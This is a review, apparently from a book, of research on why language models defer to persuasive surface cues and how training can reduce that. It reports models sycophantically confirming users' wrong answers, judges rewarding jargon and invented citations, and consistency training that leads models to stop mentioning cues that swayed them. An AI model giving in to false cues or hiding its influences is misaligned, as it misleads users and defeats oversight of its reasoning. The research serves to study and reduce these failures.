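The last of these is a real danger. In the shopping experiments of Buecheler and colleagues, a small Llama model chose the first product listed in about 97% of trials. A test that always listed the best-seller first would have made that model look almost completely persuadable, so they did not calculate the value of the cues for that model.

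As with the rankings of sources, imitation and inference are hard to tell apart except where people trust a cue they shouldn't. The training text isn't enough to distinguish them, because it mostly records what writers treated as true rather than what was true.

The ratings explanation is also incomplete, because raters reward what a model writes, while surface cues affect how it responds to what it reads. Rewarding confident answers teaches a model to sound confident, but does not necessarily teach it to believe confident documents. The link is more direct for preference models and model judges, which are used to read and evaluate answers. It is also fairly direct for agreement, since a chatbot that learns to please users may accept whatever they assert.

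### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the influence of pretraining from that of later training. They measured 32 decision biases, such as the framing effect, which makes a treatment with a "90% survival rate" sound better than one with a "10% mortality rate". Each test compares a model's response to a neutral question with its response to a version containing something that tends to bias people. Scores run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model moved in the expected direction, and zero means there was no systematic effect.

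They chose two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose fine-tuning data is public. OLMo's data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between a user and an assistant. T5's data, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The experiment had four steps:

1. Fine-tune each pretrained model on its own data three times, changing only the random seed, a number that controls chance details of training such as the order of the examples.
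2. Measure how much the bias scores vary between seeds. They varied slightly more than scores on a test of knowledge, but the averages still resembled those of the original fine-tuned models, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.
3. Swap the data, so that OLMo learns from Flan and T5 from Tulu-2, again with three seeds each.
4. Treat each finished model's 32 scores as a profile, and check whether the profiles group better by pretrained model or by fine-tuning data.

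The models' profiles grouped better by pretrained model than by fine-tuning data. The silhouette score measures this by comparing how close each profile is to its own group and to the other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.104 when Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 by fine-tuning data and 0.014 at random. They found the same pattern in six models that other developers had made from Llama 2 and Mistral. Pretraining was the stronger of the two influences, but a score of 0.104 still means that the groups overlap a great deal, so it left much of the variation unexplained.

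The experiment tested decision biases, so extending the result to persuasion cues is an inference. Two of the 32 biases come close to wording that sways models elsewhere. Framing resembles the difference between "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which strongly affected GPT-4o. The bandwagon effect, adopting a belief because others hold it, resembles social proof. These are the scores for the three seeds:

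| Pretrained model | Fine-tuning data | Framing effect | Bandwagon effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | 0.66, 0.32, 0.60 | 0.02, 0.27, −0.02 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 | 0.12, −0.01, 0.23 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.14, 0.22, 0.04 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.31 |
| T5 | Flan | −0.06, 0.09, 0.29 | −0.05, 0.05, 0.03 |

The overall profile came mainly from pretraining. Framing fits this conclusion well, with averages of about 0.5 for OLMo and 0.1 for T5 whichever data they learned from. The bandwagon effect was small and varied more from seed to seed than between the two pretrained models, so there is little reason here to attribute it to pretraining too.

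OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in the text they learned from, and the experiment treats all of these differences as pretraining. It also did not test the effect of human ratings, because both collections consist of instructions with answers to imitate.

### Why base models can look immune

If a susceptibility comes from pretraining, base models should have it, but in July 2026 most seemed not to. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with cues pointing to a wrong option, such as a user's guess or a fake earlier answer by the model itself. The researchers counted how often models switched from the right answer to the one the cue pointed to. The fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B switched about 5,950 times and the base model 11 times. Four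 of the five base models switched less than 5% as often as their fine-tuned versions, and the researchers concluded that fine-tuning largely shapes the susceptibility.

In October, three of them published evidence that much of this contrast came from the format of the prompts. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) explains that most base models rarely answer correctly when a prompt has the markers that separate a user's turn from an assistant's, so a cue has few correct answers to change. When the researchers wrote the questions as plain text, which base and fine-tuned models can both read, base models often followed the cues. On questions that both versions answered correctly without the cue, fine-tuning significantly reduced cue-following in four of six models. In one model, fine-tuning increased cue-following from 33% to 43%, but the increase was not significant when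 they scored the text the model wrote instead of its answer probabilities.

*Not Just RLHF* (2026) also traces the susceptibility to pretraining. It compared base and fine-tuned models from four families under three kinds of social pressure, and the base models gave in at least as often as the fine-tuned ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. When the pressure came from text in the assistant's role, one Qwen base model gave in 92.0% of the time, compared with 37.9% for its fine-tuned version.

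### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning still matters. In their October paper, Gupta and colleagues trained the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering requests, none of which contained a cue. In chat format, the model then followed cues at least as often as one fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. So a chatbot can start following cues without anyone rewarding it for that, simply because it has learned to do in conversation what it already did in plain text. The models trained on the small set were not good assistants, though, and answered only about half of the questions correctly even without a cue.

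Another of their experiments examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In three of five models, restoring just eight heads to the state they had without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the answers the cue had switched, across four types of cue. Copying the base model's settings for such heads into a fine-tuned model barely changed how often it followed cues. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't seem to have built the tendency to follow cues into these heads, though it may have changed other parts of the model that feed into them.

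The last stage of training made the tested models more susceptible. Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 have public versions from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The effect of cues grew in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant. Raters who like agreement can't directly explain this increase, because the rewards at this stage depended on whether answers could be verified as correct, not on people's preferences. Those raters may have influenced an earlier stage.

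Tulu-3-8B and Meta's chat model are both fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, but cues raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 15 percentage points less in Meta's model. This makes fine-tuning a more plausible reason why GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed over scarce headphones, though nobody has tested it. These experiments all used multiple-choice questions with no written reasoning, and the same heads played only a modest role in sycophantic answers to open questions.

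Fine-tuning may mostly teach a model whose words to follow. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) compared four base models with their fine-tuned versions and found that fine-tuning made false claims more influential in the user's turn and less so in the assistant's. The fall from 92.0% to 37.9% in the Qwen model fits this, since the pressure there came from the assistant's role.

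Measurements of other biases also suggest that both pretraining and fine-tuning contribute. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) followed the model Olmo-3-7B through its training. Total bias, by the paper's measure, roughly doubled to 35.8% in the first stage of fine-tuning, then rose to 46.2% and 51.5% in the next two. Part of the bias stayed close to the level it had after pretraining, and most of the growth was in a part that the paper calls shallow. Fine-tuning can also reduce biases. According to *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), Hagendorff and colleagues found that intuitive errors common in earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

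### What human raters reward

For ratings to teach a model a bad habit, the raters must first have a preference that leads them astray. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found one for confident wording. They gave models a hidden instruction to answer cautiously or authoritatively, then asked crowdworkers to mark answers that contained factual errors. The researchers carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves:

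| Hidden instruction | Answers with errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers found the fewest in them. Crowdworkers found errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in authoritative answers and at more than half their rate in cautious ones, though the researchers' percentages are rough because they checked only about 60 answers in each style. People in the EMBER test graded confident and hedged answers about equally well, probably because they could compare them with a reference answer. The crowdworkers could search the web, but that takes effort, and confident wording may have made it seem unnecessary.

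Answers rated as more assertive also tended to be rated higher in quality, with a correlation of 0.68. People could be rewarding confidence, or better answers could sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that models learn the preference. Llama 2, which Meta trained with human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of quality, but the models also differed in many other ways.

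The other suspected preference is for answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from which crowdworkers had chosen the better one. They had a language model label the answers for 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the choice with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was one of the best predictors of which answer was chosen, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers.

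Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, improved on this by separating claims that deserve agreement from those that don't. Agreeing with a user who is right is just a correct answer. They took three collections of human ratings and had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user. The figures below are the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

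| Who chose | All claims | Correct factual claims | Wrong moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Visitors to a public site that compares models (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Raters in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in two of the collections it is stronger where the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. Chatbot Arena is an exception, because its visitors favoured agreement most when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. One group's ratings may therefore teach a habit that another group's would discourage. Even good ratings might teach a model to agree too much. If most users in the data are right, agreement usually earns a reward,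 and the model may keep agreeing when a user is wrong.

None of this shows how much sycophancy the ratings produced, because the analysis did not involve training a model on them. Sharma and colleagues did track sycophancy in Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, during reinforcement learning with a preference model trained partly on human choices. Some forms of sycophancy increased, including more positive feedback on arguments the user liked. But the model was already sycophantic before this stage, so pretraining or earlier fine-tuning must have contributed.

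### How preference models exaggerate the ratings

A preference model can turn a slight human leaning into a rule. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

In a sample of training data for several widely used preference models, people chose the answer with technical jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers had it. If jargon were the only difference, a model that learned this rate exactly would score the answer with jargon higher by ln(0.544 / 0.456), or 0.18. That small margin would be enough for the model to rank the answer with jargon first in all of 100 such pairs, even though people would choose the plain answer in about 46 of them. Training a chatbot to raise its score would then reward it for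 adding jargon to every answer.

The 54.4% figure comes from Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They rewrote answers to everyday and scientific questions to be longer, vaguer, more sycophantic, more list-like or fuller of jargon, changing as little else as possible. Preference models and model judges favoured the rewritten version more than 60% of the time, and they disagreed with the majority of human readers in 39.4% of cases. Across the five features, the correlation was slightly negative with human choices (−0.12) and positive with a preference model's choices (+0.36).

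Jargon is the closest of these features to an authority marker because it can give an impression of expertise. For jargon and vagueness, the preference models made a different choice from people more than half the time, but they chose sycophantic answers no more often than people did. General-purpose models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared models with people on only 100 pairs per feature, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. A chatbot that learns from such judges could end up more sycophantic than one that learns from human ratings.

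The instructions given to a judge can also make a model more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony included the instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model with each set of criteria, and with another set that rewarded the opposite of the value. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when trained to follow the values and 36.9% when trained to do the opposite. Because the researchers had picked 20 values likely to have this effect, the experiment shows that the problem can arise, but not how common it is. When they chose 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions.

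Preference models also inherit leanings from pretraining, because developers usually make them by further training a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared preference models built on Llama and on Gemma. The Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about agency, such as personal achievement, and the Gemma-based models to words about connection with others. More preference data narrowed the gap, but in some models it was still large after training on more than 630,000 preferences. A leaning that a chatbot gets from its preference model may therefore come from that model's pretraining rather than from the raters.

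### Imitation or inference

The evidence from training stages shows when a susceptibility appears, but not whether the model is copying people or estimating what is true. Models can learn which sources deserve trust. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), researchers trained a model on statements carrying one of two tags, one for reliable statements and one for unreliable ones. They then trained it on new statements with the same tags, and it absorbed more from those with the reliable tag. The model had not been told which tag to trust, but had learned this from how useful each tag was for predicting other text. This is the kind of learning the inference explanation requires. Real text is messier, since "experts say" introduces both sound claims and nonsense.

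Models match people only unevenly, which slightly favors inference over imitation as the explanation. Models often discounted experts outside their field and rated a spiritual leader as a better source of New Age statements than a scientist, the reverse of what people did. Inference explains both results more easily than imitation of people's trust in scientists does. The weak effect of scarcity also fits inference, because low stock is weak evidence of quality.

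Other results are evidence against inference, or at least against accurate inference. Models followed a false claim more readily when a second copy appeared, although the copy added no evidence. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tested 56 model versions on factual questions. An expert's endorsement of a wrong answer changed the model's answer in 55% of trials, a random person's testimonial in 46%, and a majority's opinion in only 21%. One random person's testimonial should rarely be better evidence than a majority's opinion. In the same tests, social wording that did not point to a wrong answer had an effect of less than 1%, so the models were not just reacting to extra text in the prompt.

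The kind of cue sometimes hardly matters. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested five persuasion tactics on models in simulated emergency-care consultations. Success rates ranged from 35.1% for simple assertion in advance to 39.3% for pressure from citations, and no difference between tactics was statistically significant. If the susceptibility came from imitation or inference, some tactics should work clearly better than others. A simpler explanation is a general readiness to give in, which fine-tuning for agreeable answers could produce.

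How a program responds to persuasive wording depends heavily on what it learns to predict. Like a language model, a simple spam filter learns from text that people wrote, but its training messages are labeled as spam or not spam, so all it learns about "100% guaranteed" is that the phrase is evidence of spam. It can't be imitating readers who found the phrase convincing, because its data contains no such reactions, and no rater rewarded it for agreeing with anyone. In pretraining, a language model usually gets no label marking an advertisement as dishonest. It learns to predict what comes next, which after "100% guaranteed" is often more praise for the product.

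The same language model can learn both to follow persuasive cues and to treat them as warning signs. After Tang and Li fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on labelled email to filter spam, the models treated the vocabulary of spam as evidence of spam. General-purpose models without this training were also more cautious with emails that used overt authority and urgency, but models follow experts when they answer questions or recommend products. Both people and models vary in how they respond to a cue, so training could not simply copy a fixed response from one to the other.

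## Training models to give cues less weight

Developers can weaken a model's response to surface cues by warning it, having it check its own verdict, altering its internal activity or training it further, each of which has worked in at least some experiments. The main danger is that a model will learn to ignore good advice along with bad. Many of the experiments could not detect this because their cues always pointed to a wrong answer.

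### Two ways to mishandle a correction

Suppose that users sometimes tell a model its answer is wrong. A stubborn model resists 95% of false corrections but accepts only 40% of true ones. A balanced model resists 85% of false corrections and accepts 85% of true ones. This is how many of 1,000 corrections each would handle properly:

| True corrections | Stubborn model | Balanced model |
|---|---|---|
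| 100 of 1,000 | 855 + 40 = 895 | 765 + 85 = 850 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 475 + 200 = 675 | 425 + 425 = 850 |

If s is the share of corrections that are true, the two models do equally well when

0.95 × (1 − s) + 0.40 × s = 0.85

which gives s = 0.10 / 0.55, or about 18%. Below that share the stubborn model does better, as long as both kinds of mistake are equally costly. A model that is nearly always right, or that mostly meets people trying to mislead it, will receive few true corrections. A model that helps a specialist with hard problems will receive more. A test with only false corrections would put the stubborn model ahead by 10 points and miss its weakness entirely.

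### Warning the model

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the instructions that names the cue and tells the model not to be swayed by it. In October 2026, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* tested such warnings on three model judges and seven kinds of bias. To test authority bias, it used 500 pairs of answers in which the right answer was plainly written and the wrong one cited invented studies and institutions. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer. The last two columns show the results for two methods that add a critique after the first verdict.

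| Judge | No warning | Warning | Judge critiques itself | Separate trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |

Warnings helped most with authority bias. Across the 21 combinations of judge and bias, they raised performance in 13 and lowered it in seven, by at most 1.8 percentage points.

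These gains don't show that the judges weighed citations more sensibly, because the answer with citations was always wrong. A judge that always rejected the answer with citations would have had a perfect score. When Zhao and colleagues gave judges strict instructions to ignore citations, the judges also missed most of the real differences in support.

Warnings were less effective against repetition. Schuster and colleagues warned 13 models about it, but only the largest Llama returned to its original ranking of sources. An instruction that mentioned credibility but not repetition worked slightly less well.

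### Having a judge check its own verdict

In the self-critique method, the judge gives a verdict, writes an analysis of whether a bias influenced it, and decides again. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, the method improved results in 20 of the 21 combinations. The largest gain was 15 points, for Gemma's tendency to choose long-winded wrong answers.

For authority cues, a warning before the verdict worked better than self-critique. The warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 initially wrong verdicts on these questions, and self-critique corrected 28. In its critiques, Claude typically recognised that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still called the verdict unbiased because the chosen answer was relevant to the question.

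Self-critique does not strictly require knowing which cue to look for. Claude's accuracy on the authority questions was 80.8% when the instructions asked only about "any systematic bias" and 84.4% when they named the bias. It was also 84.4% when they described all seven biases without saying which one applied. Telling Claude that another model had given the verdict changed the results by at most 0.8 points, so it did not seem to be more lenient because the verdict was its own.

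The separate critic was a smaller model that other researchers had trained to detect four of the seven biases. For the three biases it wasn't trained to detect, it made the judges worse in five of nine cases, by up to 2.6 points, though it helped all three judges with authority bias. Both kinds of critique require extra model runs for every verdict, which adds up to a lot of computation when a developer grades millions of answers.

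### Subtracting an internal signal for expertise

A developer can change a model's internal activity as it processes text, instead of giving it more text. Kumar and Chopra had made models change correct answers to wrong ones by adding the signal of an endorsement to the models' activity. In January 2026, Mammen and colleagues tried the reverse, subtracting a signal for expertise.

They wrote correct answers to about 90 questions in several styles, from a professor's technical prose to a high-school student's casual explanation, without naming the supposed writer. They recorded the model's activity as it read each answer, and calculated for each layer

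expertise signal = average activity for expert-style answers − average activity for beginner-style answers

They then subtracted this signal while the model answered questions that included a misleading endorsement from a physician. Accuracy moved back towards what it was without the endorsement. Subtraction tended to work best in roughly the middle third of the model's layers.

The result is good evidence of transfer, because a signal that came only from writing style reduced the effect of a job title. The method needs little data and no retraining, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models rarely have.

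Mammen and colleagues reported the effect of subtraction only for wrong endorsements. Subtraction would presumably also remove some of the benefit of correct ones, but how much is unknown.

### Retraining preference models on edited answers

A preference model that rewards jargon can pass the habit on to every chatbot that learns from it, so it makes sense to correct the preference model first. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with edited answers:

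1. Take pairs of answers from the existing training data in which people preferred one answer and neither answer contains the unwanted feature, such as jargon.
2. Have a language model rewrite the rejected answer to add the feature while changing as little else as possible.
3. Add the preferred answer and the rewritten one to the training data, still marking the first as better.
4. Mix in ordinary examples and continue training the preference model.

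On average across five features, the preference models disagreed with the majority of human readers in 32.5% of cases, down from 39.4%. The gap between how often models and people chose the answer with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of preference models, hardly changed.

Training overcorrected for lists and sycophancy, although the averages don't show it. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original models had not favoured lists or sycophancy more than people did, so they had no excess preference to correct.

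The design of the examples makes overcorrection likely. In every new pair, the answer with the feature loses, so the model gets no example of a list or technical term making an answer better. Adding some pairs in which the answer with the feature wins might help. The main tests covered only features the models had trained on, so they can't show whether a preference model that has learned to discount jargon would also discount a false citation.

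### Training for the same answer with and without a cue

The methods so far need someone to say which answer is better or which cue is misleading. Consistency training needs less supervision, because the model's own answer to a question without the cue becomes the target when the cue is present. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced the method for language models in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. Training makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

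loss = −log P(y | question with the cue)

Here y is the model's complete response to the plain question before training. Suppose the model answers "A" to a plain question, but gives "A" a probability of only 20% when a user suggests "B". The loss is −ln 0.20, or 1.61. If training raises the probability to 90%, the loss falls to 0.11.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this with a version that works on internal activity:

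loss = average of ‖activity with the cue − original activity without the cue‖²

The average covers all layers and the part of the text that both prompts share at the end. The double bars stand for the distance between two patterns of activity. The researchers trained five Google models on questions in which a user preferred a wrong answer, and tested them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam whose questions were not in the training data. These are the shares of questions on which the models avoided the user's wrong answer:

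| Model | Before training | Matching responses | Matching activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The two versions did about equally well. Accuracy on the unaltered exam changed by between −1.2 and +1.8 points after training to match responses, and by between −2.5 and +1.9 points after training to match activity. Using the model's own responses as targets matters. When the researchers trained Gemini on responses from the much older GPT-3.5 instead, its accuracy on the exam fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

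The user's suggestion was always wrong in this experiment. The method trains the model to give its first answer, whether or not that answer is right, so a model trained this way should also ignore a user who is right. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much. When they used the method against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests), the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on one test of harmless requests that looked harmful, the share Gemini answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%.

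### Whether consistency carries over to new cues

A developer can't train against every cue in advance, so the method is much more useful if training on one cue also works on others. Chua and colleagues trained a model on one kind of cue and found less biased reasoning on eight others. The method needs a version of the question without the cue, so it can't target some biases directly. One example is a bias toward options in a certain position, because every multiple-choice question lists its options in some order.

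A later test had mixed results. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained two models to ignore a stranger's argument for a wrong answer, then tested them with five other cues on a new, much harder set of questions. Llama-3.1-8B followed the new cues less often, but GPT-OSS-20B did not on average, mainly because it became more likely to stick to a wrong answer that the researchers had presented as its own earlier reply. The questions were so hard that the models got at most about a quarter right without a cue, so some of the switches to the cued answer were probably due to chance.

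In the same experiment, when a cue did change an answer, the trained models mentioned it less often in their reasoning. The target response never mentions the cue, because the plain question had none, so training penalises any mention of it. Someone reading the reasoning to find out what influenced an answer would be more likely to miss the cue.

Imran and colleagues proposed rate matching to avoid this. It compares only how often the model chooses the cued answer, and leaves the rest of the response free. The model answers each question many times with and without the cue, and each response to the question with the cue earns

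reward = −(p − p₀) × (T − p)

where p is the share of responses that choose the cued answer when the cue is present, p₀ is that share without the cue, and T is 1 for a response that chooses the cued answer and 0 for one that does not. If the shares are 40% and 5%, a response that chooses the cued answer earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that does not earns −0.35 × −0.40 = +0.14. The rewards shrink to zero as the two shares converge.

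On the new cues, rate matching reduced cue-following as much as ordinary consistency training did in Llama, and more in GPT-OSS. It did not significantly reduce mentions of any new cue, though GPT-OSS mentioned the cue it was trained on less often. Rate matching worked with 64 training questions, whereas the ordinary method needed at least 2,000. But each question required 256 responses, so rate matching used much more computation.

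### When the model's own answer is the problem

Consistency training relies on the model behaving well when the cue is absent. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They first made models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on arithmetic problems in which users were always right and the model always agreed. After this, many of the models also confirmed users' wrong answers.

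Consistency training made these models more sycophantic on average. The version that matches activity raised sycophancy by 18.8 points, and this increase was reliable, as sycophancy fell in only 10% of the runs. The version that matches responses raised it by 10.0 points, but sycophancy fell in 35% of those runs, so this increase was not reliable. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to their own models already being so sycophantic that the target responses often contained the unwanted behaviour.

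The danger seems smaller for ordinary chatbots. Across several kinds of consistency training, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points when the researchers started from Llama base models, but fell by only 0.2 points when they started from versions that Meta had fine-tuned as assistants. Developers should therefore correct a model's ordinary answers before they train it to repeat them.

### Teaching a model that a copy adds nothing

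Ignoring a cue completely is easiest to defend when it carries no information. A second copy of the same record from the same source is a clear case. Schuster and colleagues applied a form of consistency training to it, with a second goal of preserving the model's preferences between sources. They trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models, to minimise

loss = 0.2 × D(original, no repeat ‖ trained, no repeat) + 0.8 × D(original, no repeat ‖ trained, with repeat)

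D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The first term keeps the trained model close to the original on ordinary pairs of records. The second trains it to give the original model's answer even when one record appears twice.

Training used 1,500 pairs of conflicting records from newspapers and named people, and took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The test used government agencies and social media users, which were absent from the training data, and different invented people and things. The results below combine fine-tuning with an instruction to consider credibility, so they don't show what fine-tuning achieved alone:

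| Sources in conflict | Shift caused by repetition, before | After | Preference for government without repetition, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and no source | 45.9 points | 9.6 points | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Government and social media | 33.2 points | 7.2 points | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |

The effect of repetition fell by up to 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its preference for a government record over one with no source, so it became somewhat less sensitive to a cue it probably should use. Its preference for government sources over social media grew.

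The method carried over to new sources, but it wasn't tested on other kinds of task, because every test used a pair of tables with one conflicting fact. In that setting, software could delete the duplicate instead. The training would be more useful for real documents, which often repeat a claim in different words, if it still worked on them.

### Training on true and false corrections together

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) addresses the trade-off between stubbornness and gullibility. Its method, persuasion-balanced training, rewards a model for keeping a right answer and for giving up a wrong one.

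The training data came from conversations between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, about trivia questions with known answers:

1. Each model answers the question separately, so that they have a chance to disagree.
2. They take turns to persuade and respond. The persuader tries logic, emotion and credibility, and the other model produces both a receptive and a resistant reply. The conversation branches into a tree of up to four turns.
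3. Each reply scores one point if its answer is right, plus the scores of all the replies that follow from it.
4. Where two alternative replies to the same message give different answers, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred example.
5. The researchers discard some of the examples of resistance, which are more common, until the two kinds are balanced.
6. They fine-tune the model on the preferred replies, then train it to make the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the other.

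For example, a reply that defends the right answer and leads to two more right answers scores 3. An alternative that gives in but is followed by one right answer later in the conversation scores 1, so the first reply becomes the preferred one. In another conversation, the model starts with a wrong answer, and the preferred reply is the one that gives in.

The researchers compared this with training only on resistance and only on acceptance. They tested the models on new trivia conversations, half with a false correction and half with a true one. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B:

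| Training | Resisted false corrections | Accepted true corrections | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Acceptance only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resistance only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training for resistance alone left the model almost unable to accept a true correction. It did not improve resistance in this model either, probably because some training runs produced models that refused to answer. Balanced training improved both abilities, although the conversations came from much smaller models.

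For Mistral-7B, as in the invented example, the better method depends on the share of corrections that are true. Resistance training gave 64.7% resistance and 22.4% acceptance, while balanced training gave 53.0% and 59.2%. By the same calculation, resistance training is better only if fewer than about 24% of corrections are true. Even with balanced training, Mistral accepted slightly fewer true corrections than the untrained model, which had accepted 65.6%.

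Some tests used tasks that were not in the training. In one, which drew its questions from other collections, an opponent argued for false claims over several rounds. The 70B model adopted the false claim 60.8% of the time without training, 22.7% after balanced training and 15.1% after resistance training. This test contained no true corrections, so it favored resistance training, as it would favor a model that never changed its answer. Another test challenged the model's answers with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the balanced model's stayed at about 73%.

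The training also helped on questions that require common-sense reasoning. When the 70B model without this training discussed these with an 8B model, their average final accuracy was 78.5% if the small model answered first and 73.2% if the large one did. With the balanced 70B model, the figures were 77.7% and 78.5%, so the order hardly mattered.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what made a balanced 8B model change its answer. The probabilities the model itself assigned to the two answers predicted its decision in 96% of cases, and how confident each speaker sounded did not significantly improve the prediction. This is encouraging evidence that the model resists confident wording, but the analysis did not vary speakers' titles or credentials, so it can't show whether the model would also resist a false endorsement from a physician. A model that decides by plausibility can also reject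 a false correction only if its own knowledge makes the right answer seem more likely, and it may reject a true correction that sounds improbable.

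## Should training remove the inherited susceptibility?

A model that ignored every surface cue would be safe from a seller who invents an expert, but it would also ignore real experts who were right. Developers therefore need to decide how a model should treat cues before they train it to resist them. They could take one of three positions:

- Removal: the model should answer as if the cue were absent.
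- Retention: the model should go on responding to cues, either because cues carry information or because researchers need models that react as people do.
- Weighting: the model should keep recognising cues, but give little weight to those that a dishonest writer could easily produce.

Weighting looks like the best aim for an assistant that advises people, although it asks much more of the model than removal does.

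### When every seller copies the endorsement

The choice depends on the evidential value of cues, and that can change. Suppose half of the kettles on a website are good, and an expert endorsement appears on 45% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule,

P(good | endorsed) = (0.45 × 0.5) / (0.45 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.90

The endorsement raises a shopper's confidence that a kettle is good from 50% to 90%. A missing endorsement lowers it only to about 37%, because most good kettles don't have one either.

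Other sellers then notice that endorsed kettles sell well, and begin to copy the phrase:

| Good kettles with the phrase | Bad kettles with the phrase | Correct probability that an endorsed kettle is good | Answer from a reader using the old weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| 45% | 25% | 64% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| 45% | 90% | 33% | 90% |

Once every seller uses the phrase, the chance that a kettle described with it is good returns to 50%, but a reader who still gives the phrase its old weight is 90% sure of every kettle, even though half are bad. If mainly dishonest sellers adopt it, as in the last row, the phrase becomes a warning sign, as "100% guaranteed" is to a spam filter.

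The weight a language model gives to persuasive wording can easily be out of date, because the model learned from text written before its training ended and sellers can change their descriptions at any time. Spam filters have the same problem, but their operators can retrain them on new mail that users have sorted. Product listings rarely come with labels showing which ones were honest.

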